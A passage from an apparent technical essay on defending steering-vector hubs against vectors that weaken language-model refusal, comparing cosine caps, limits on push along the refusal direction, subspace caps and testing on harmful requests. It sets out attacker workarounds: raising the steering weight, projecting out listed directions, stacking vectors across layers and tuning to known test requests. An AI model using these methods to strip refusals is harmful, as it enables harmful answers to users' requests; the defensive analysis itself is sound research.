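In the example with $b = 1$, the uncapped push was 0.55. To match it, a vector at the 0.10 cap needs 5.4 times the weight, and a vector at the 0.30 cap needs 1.7 times. If the starting weight is 2, those weights are 10.9 and 3.5. Aidakhmetov and colleagues used weights of up to 4, so 3.5 wouldn't look unusual. If the model still gives coherent answers at that weight, the attacker loses none of the push along $r$ under a cap of 0.30.

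Turning up the weight also strengthens everything else in the vector, and at some point the model stops making sense. Taimeskhanov and colleagues measured this through cross-entropy, which is higher when a model predicts ordinary text less well. Near a weight of zero, the increase is proportional to the square of the weight:

$$\Delta \text{CE} \approx c\,\alpha^2.$$

Using 1.7 times the weight therefore does about three times the damage, and 5.4 times the weight does about 30 times the damage. The formula stops being accurate at higher weights, where the damage levels off because the model has stopped responding to the prompt at all. Language models rescale their activations to a standard size before choosing the next token. If $\alpha v$ is much larger than the original activation $h$, hardly anything of $h$ is left after the rescaling:

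$$\text{norm}(h + \alpha v) \to \text{norm}(v) \quad \text{as } \alpha \to \infty.$$

A model in this state can't answer a harmful request because the request no longer affects its output.

Problems usually start well before that point. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that all of Qwen3.5-27B's answers to 313 requests remained coherent at a weight of 1, but only 63 did at a weight of 3 and 4 at a weight of 5. If Llama's lower-case vector behaved similarly, an attacker who restored the full push would lose almost every answer to incoherence under a cap of 0.10, but might keep a good share of them under a cap of 0.30. The comparison is loose, because the Qwen experiment steered 16 layers at once, and a weight of 1 doesn't mean the same thing for different vectors.

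Aidakhmetov and colleagues found that the range of usable weights on Llama can be narrow. In most of their tests, they applied the vector only while the model read the prompt. When they also applied the uncapped lower-case vector at every step of the answer, a weight of 1.75 gave an attack success rate of 40 percent, but at a weight of 2 the model started repeating itself. They counted repetitive and incoherent answers as safe, so too high a weight would lower an attacker's measured success rate. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found a similar pattern with character traits. As the weight increased, the traits strengthened and then faded, while coherence fell throughout.

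According to the theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues, the best weight also depends on the prompt, so any single weight an attacker recommends will be too low for some requests and too high for others.

### A limit on the push itself

A defender can limit $p$ directly. If $\hat r$ is $r$ scaled to length 1, the rule is

$$\alpha\, v \cdot \hat r \le \kappa.$$

To choose $\kappa$, the defender can add $r$ alone to the model at increasing strengths and find the largest strength at which the attack success rate is still acceptable. Testing with jailbreak prompts as well as plain requests gives a stricter limit. This measures the model's response along $r$ directly, so the defender doesn't have to guess how the response changes with strength.

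For a vector with a positive component along $r$, the rule amounts to a maximum weight:

$$\alpha_{\max} = \frac{\kappa}{v \cdot \hat r}.$$

Suppose the limit $\kappa$ on the push along $r$ is 0.5. A vector with a length of 4 and a cosine of 0.10 has a component of 0.4 along $r$, so users can apply it at weights up to 1.25. If its cosine is 0.02, the component is 0.08 and the maximum weight is 6.25. Both vectors would pass a cosine cap of 0.10 at any weight, but at a weight of 3 the first would push the model by 1.2 along $r$, more than twice the limit.

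The right value of $\kappa$ varies widely between models because their activations differ in size, so a limit that makes sense for one model could be useless for another. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* looks for the smallest strength that makes a model refuse at least 90 percent of harmful requests without too many refusals of harmless ones. With a refusal direction scaled to length 1, it chooses a strength of 100 for Gemma-2-9B and 2.5 for Llama-3-8B. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tests weights of up to 5,000 on a Gemma model but only up to 500 on a Qwen model, whose activations are smaller.

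Defenders can reduce this problem by measuring a vector relative to the activation it changes:

$$\rho = \frac{\lVert \alpha v \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}.$$

*Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model between calm and stormy prose, uses this measure with values from 0.05 to 0.5. Steering worked best in the middle layers at moderate to high values, but coherence declined as $\rho$ increased.

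If a model stays coherent only while $\rho$ is below some $\rho_{\max}$, then a vector that passes a cosine cap can push it along $r$ by at most

$$p \le \tau\,\rho_{\max}\,\lVert h \rVert.$$

This gives the defender another way to choose $\tau$. A cosine cap is strict enough by itself if

$$\tau \le \frac{\kappa}{\rho_{\max}\,\lVert h \rVert},$$

because any vector strong enough to exceed $\kappa$ would also make the model incoherent. Suppose activations have a length of 20, answers fall apart when $\rho$ exceeds 0.5, and $\kappa$ is again 0.5. The longest usable vector then has a length of 10 after weighting. A cap of 0.10 would let it push the model by 1.0, so the defender would have to lower the cap to 0.05. In practice $\rho_{\max}$ depends on the direction of the vector, and an attacker would look for directions that the model tolerates unusually well.

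Limiting $\rho$ directly avoids that uncertainty and also restricts the part of the vector perpendicular to $r$, which can be harmful too. According to *The Rogue Scalpel*, steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful answers from 0 to between 1 and 13 percent. Some of the harm from a capped vector could therefore come from its overall length, and a limit on $\alpha\,v \cdot \hat r$ alone wouldn't prevent that harm.

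A hub can check the recommended weight when someone uploads a vector, but it can't stop users from choosing a higher one later, so the program that applies the vector would have to enforce any limit on the weight. None of the eight steering libraries and tools that Yan and colleagues audited in 2026, including llama.cpp, limits how large a change a vector can make.

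## Harmful effects outside the listed direction

A similarity cap compares a vector with the one direction $r$ that the defender has listed. The cap gives more protection when more of the model's refusal behaviour depends on that direction.

### Evidence for one refusal direction and for several

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues claimed that a single direction in activation space mediates refusal. Removing this direction from a model's activations makes the model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. If nothing else influenced refusal, a strict enough cap on this direction would stop any steering vector from weakening refusal.

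The refusal direction also matters in models with very different designs. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) found a rotation that lines up the activations of Llama-3.1-8B with those of Falcon-Mamba-7B, which has no attention layers. When they applied this rotation to Llama's refusal direction and removed the resulting direction from Falcon-Mamba, the model answered harmful requests that it would otherwise refuse. Removing a random direction had much less effect. This is good evidence that the refusal direction is important, but it doesn't rule out other important directions.

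Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for others. Instead of subtracting averages, they used gradient descent to find directions with three properties. Removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it leaves the answers to harmless requests unchanged. They then extended the search to whole cones of such directions:

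$$\mathcal{R}_N = \{\lambda_1 b_1 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\}, \quad \text{excluding } 0.$$

The $b_i$ are perpendicular vectors of length 1 that form the edges of the cone. The researchers drew 256 random directions from each cone and measured the attack success rate after removing each one. They found cones with up to five dimensions in every model they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. The weakest directions in a cone became much less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

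Whether a cap rejects a harmful vector depends on where $r$ lies. Suppose a model has a five-dimensional cone of directions that weaken refusal. If $r$ runs through the centre of the cone, its cosine with each edge is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.45, and a cap of 0.10 rejects a vector along any edge. If $r$ is itself an edge, its cosine with the other four is zero, and the cap accepts vectors along all four.

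Two perpendicular directions can affect each other because later layers transform the activations. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed a direction perpendicular to the usual refusal direction, the usual one also weakened in later layers. A vector that passes the cap in the layer where a user adds it could therefore still push the model along $r$ in later layers.

To find directions that don't work through each other, the researchers imposed a stricter condition. Two directions $u$ and $w$ are representationally independent if, in every layer,

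$$\cos(h, u) = \cos(h_{-w}, u) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(h, w) = \cos(h_{-u}, w),$$

where $h_{-w}$ is the activation after removing $w$ from the model. They found several such directions, each independent of the usual refusal direction and of all the earlier ones. Removing any of them worked clearly better than removing a random direction, but success declined as the list grew. In Gemma-2-2B, removing four or more together worked better than removing the usual direction alone.

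An attacker who had to avoid a growing list of directions would face a similar search, so the decline is mildly encouraging for defenders. However, these attack success rates come from removing directions from the activations, whereas a steering vector adds one, and removing and adding don't always have equally strong effects.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to safety. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, from February 2026, compares directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including hate speech, help with crimes, professional advice, questions that lack necessary information, and requests that treat the model as a person. Each direction comes from 32 requests that the model should decline and 32 harmless ones. (For one of the 11 kinds, the refused requests are harmless too, and the model is wrong to decline them.)

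In Gemma-2-9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Safety-related directions were closer to each other than to the directions for unclear or impossible requests.

A cosine of 0.4 to 0.6 is far above a cap of 0.10, so a defender who listed one of these directions would reject a vector that pointed along most of the others. But an attacker who knows the list can remove the component along the listed direction. If the listed and unlisted directions have a cosine of 0.5, the trimmed vector still has a cosine of $\sqrt{1-0.5^2}$, or 0.87, with the unlisted one.

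In the same paper, steering along any of the 11 directions had largely the same effect, which is a possible defense of the single-direction view. With ten of them, each of three models refused at least 88 percent of the requests it should refuse and at least 85 percent of the harmless ones. The eleventh, the direction for incomplete requests, worked less well on two of the models. Refusing nearly everything would hide most differences between directions, but the balance between correct and mistaken refusals was also similar at lower steering strengths. The directions differed mainly in how the models worded their refusals.

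This result is about making models refuse more, but an attacker wants them to refuse less. The choice of direction mattered much more when the researchers removed directions. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that each model then stopped refusing.

| Direction removed | Qwen-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9 | 14.1 | 0.0 |
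| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| One direction computed from all 11 kinds of request | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

The last row supports a weaker version of the single-direction claim, in which one direction can account for most refusals, but only if it is computed from a varied set of requests. A defender with room for one direction on the list should compute it that way. The numbers also depend on the test set. According to the paper, removing a safety-based direction made refusals fall sharply on some sets of safety-related requests, but in this table's test the main safety direction got Gemma to stop refusing only 1.8 percent of the time.

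The paper attributes the pattern to a core of internal features that all kinds of refusal share, plus more specialised features that determine the style. Adding any of the directions activates the shared core, which would explain why they all increase refusals.

In models that reason in writing, refusal also depends on the text they have already produced. *Beyond a Single Direction* tested a reasoning version of Llama-8B on 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. Steering against refusal made it comply with 39 if it had to keep its original chain of thought, and with 94 if it could write a new one. When the researchers switched off the steering but kept the new chain of thought, the model still complied with 48. A vector that changed the reasoning in some other way might therefore prevent refusal with only a small component along $r$, though the experiment steered only along the refusal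 direction.

### Vectors made for other purposes

A vector that has a low cosine to $r$ but still makes a model do harm would be more direct evidence against a cap. Two studies from 2026 found harmful vectors that were not built from harmful requests, but neither reports the vectors' overlap with $r$.

Xiong and colleagues tested their JSON and compliance vectors on 400 harmful requests, first alone and then with an automated jailbreak that keeps rewriting the request. These are the attack success rates in percent:

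| Model | Requests alone: none / JSON / compliance | With jailbreak: none / JSON / compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0 / 11.5 / 16 | 77 / 88.8 / 94.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 2 / 20 / 38.5 | 71 / 79.5 / 81.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.3 / 15.5 / 25.5 | 71 / 90.3 / 93.5 |

A cap would probably catch the compliance vector. The researchers got it by comparing the beginnings of refusals and compliant answers and choosing the sign that leads away from refusal, so its cosine with $r$ should be high. The JSON vector is the better test because its source texts differ only in whether they ask for JSON.

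Weak evidence suggests that even the JSON vector pushes the model along $r$. The researchers drew a two-dimensional map of Llama-3-8B's activations in layer 30, a late layer, with a line separating harmful from harmless requests. JSON steering moved 58 percent of the harmful requests over the line to the harmless side, which is roughly the direction in which $r$ points. But such maps distort distances, so they can't provide a cosine. The researchers also added the vector in layer 6, so the push may have arisen between layers 6 and 30. If so, a cap applied in layer 6 could miss it.

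*Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* derives vectors from fine-tuning. The researchers trained a model to write insecure code, then ran the original and the fine-tuned model on the same 6,000 programming requests. The vector for layer $\ell$ is the average difference between their activations:

$$v_\ell = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\bar h_\ell^{\text{tuned}}(x_i) - \bar h_\ell^{\text{original}}(x_i)\right),$$

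where $\bar h_\ell(x_i)$ is the average over all tokens of request $x_i$. Adding these vectors to the original Qwen3.5-27B raised the share of coherent harmful answers from 0 to 23 percent on one set of harmful requests and from 0 to 35 percent on another. The harmful answers covered all 16 categories in the two sets, most of which have nothing to do with code. Vectors from bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports also increased harmful answers.

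The vectors' effect depended on what the fine-tuning had taught. When the researchers fine-tuned on secure code instead, the resulting vectors produced no harmful answers to the 613 requests, and all but one of the answers were coherent. So the harm didn't come simply from the vectors being large or related to programming.

The paper describes the effect as broad misalignment, but both test sets consist of requests that a safe model should refuse. Qwen refused every request in the first set before steering. A vector that only weakened refusal could produce the same numbers, and a cap on $r$ might well reject it. To find out, the researchers could measure each vector's cosine with $r$ in its own layer, then project $r$ out and repeat the test. If a vector that originally passed the cap stayed harmful after the projection, that would show that the cap misses harmful effects outside $r$.

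Li and colleagues came closest to such a test with their study of nine untampered vectors, in which most of the effect on safety remained after projection. But the vectors with the largest effects also tended to have the largest cosines, so a cap on cosine could still have rejected many of them.

The fine-tuning vectors raise two practical problems for a hub even if they overlap with $r$. A user can't recompute them from the published requests alone, because the calculation also needs the fine-tuned model. They also come in sets, with four vectors for four consecutive layers of Qwen3.5-27B. If each vector is just within a cap and they have similar lengths, their combined push along $r$ can be up to about four times that of a single vector, so a hub would need to limit the total.

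### Extending the cap to several directions

A defender who knows of several harmful directions can list them all. Let $u_1, \dots, u_k$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the same subspace as the $k$ listed directions. The subspace cap limits the length of $v$'s projection onto this subspace relative to the length of $v$:

$$\frac{\sqrt{(v \cdot u_1)^2 + \dots + (v \cdot u_k)^2}}{\lVert v \rVert} \le \tau.$$

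With one direction, this is the two-sided cap $|\cos(v, r)| \le \tau$. With several, it is stricter than a separate cap on each. A vector with a cosine of 0.09 to each of five perpendicular directions passes five separate caps of 0.10, but its ratio for the subspace is $\sqrt{5 \times 0.09^2}$, or 0.20, so it fails a subspace cap of 0.10. An attacker therefore can't get around the subspace cap, as they could the separate caps, by spreading the push over all the listed directions.

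Adding directions also raises the ratio for harmless vectors. The squared cosines between a vector and all $d$ perpendicular directions of the space add up to 1, so for a random vector each one averages $1/d$. The ratio for $k$ of them is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{d}}.$$

For $d = 4{,}096$, this is 0.016 with one direction and 0.035 with five. With 41 directions it reaches 0.10, and a cap at that level would reject about half of all random vectors.

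Honest vectors cause trouble much sooner, because they share features with the listed directions. Suppose their cosine with each of five perpendicular listed directions varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. A two-sided cap of 0.10 on one direction would reject about 5 percent of them, but the same cap on all five would reject about 21 percent. Returning to about 5 percent would require raising the cap to about 0.13, which would let an attacker who uses only one of the directions push about 30 percent further along it.

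The defender can avoid some of these rejections by counting only pushes that weaken refusal. If the $u_i$ are the edges of a cone of anti-refusal directions, the rule becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{\max(0, v \cdot u_1)^2 + \dots + \max(0, v \cdot u_k)^2}}{\lVert v \rVert} \le \tau.$$

In the same example, this version rejects 21 percent of honest vectors at a cap of 0.10. It works only if people add the vector with the sign the defender tested.

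It also helps to list a direction only if pushing the model along it produces harmful answers, which the defender can test. Listing the direction for incomplete requests, for example, would mostly block vectors that stop a model from asking for clarification.

But no usable list can cover every harmful direction. Wollschläger and colleagues say other regions that mediate refusal may remain undiscovered, and *The Rogue Scalpel* found that steering in random directions can produce some harmful answers. Listing all $d$ directions would cover these cases, but the ratio would then be 1 for every vector, so the cap would reject them all.

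### Testing the vector on harmful requests

A defender can instead add the vector to the model, send it harmful requests and count the harmful answers. This test needs no list of directions, and it detects a loss of refusal regardless of how the vector causes it. Xiong and colleagues recommend this kind of test before deployment, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layers change. Their JSON vector would have clearly failed, because it raised Llama-3-8B's attack success rate from 2 to 20 percent.

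The test takes far more computation than a cap, which needs only a few multiplications per vector. It also covers only the requests that the defender thinks of. The insecure-code vectors made Gemma3-12B give harmful answers to 15 percent of one set of requests, but to none of the requests about financial advice. A defender who tested only financial requests would have accepted these vectors.

Plain requests may also be too easy for the model to refuse. Xiong and colleagues tested the compliance vector on GPT-OSS-20B, a newer open model, with 50 requests. Harmful answers rose from none to 3 on plain requests, which could be chance. With the automated jailbreak, they rose from 31 to 42. Any small test is weak evidence of safety. If a vector makes a model answer 3 percent of harmful requests, a test with 100 requests has about a 5 percent chance of finding no harmful answers.

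The strength of the steering matters just as much. In one series of tests on Qwen3.5-27B with the insecure-code vectors, the number of coherent harmful answers to 313 requests changed like this:

| Weight | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 1 | 27 | 117 | 40 | 0 |

At a weight of 5, the model produced mostly nonsense, so the zero doesn't mean the vector is safe. A defender who tested only weights of 1 and 5 would have found almost nothing. The test therefore has to cover the range of weights people might use and check whether the answers make sense.

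Whether a vector passes a screen can also depend on how the screen decides which answers are harmful. Xiong and colleagues used two automated judges to measure how often Llama-3-8B refused harmful requests from the same benchmark. Adding the compliance vector lowered the refusal rate from 25 to 11 percent according to one judge, and from 86 to 30 percent according to the other. A hub that rejects vectors for lowering refusals by more than 20 points would accept this one with the first judge and reject it with the second.

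An attacker who knows the test requests can look for a vector that makes the model behave well on those requests and badly on others. The defender can make this harder by keeping some of the requests private and replacing them regularly. Testing with harmful requests also doesn't reveal some attacks, such as the brand-promoting plug-in of Yan and colleagues. To catch that kind of attack, a defender would have to ask the model for ordinary product advice and compare its answers with and without the vector.
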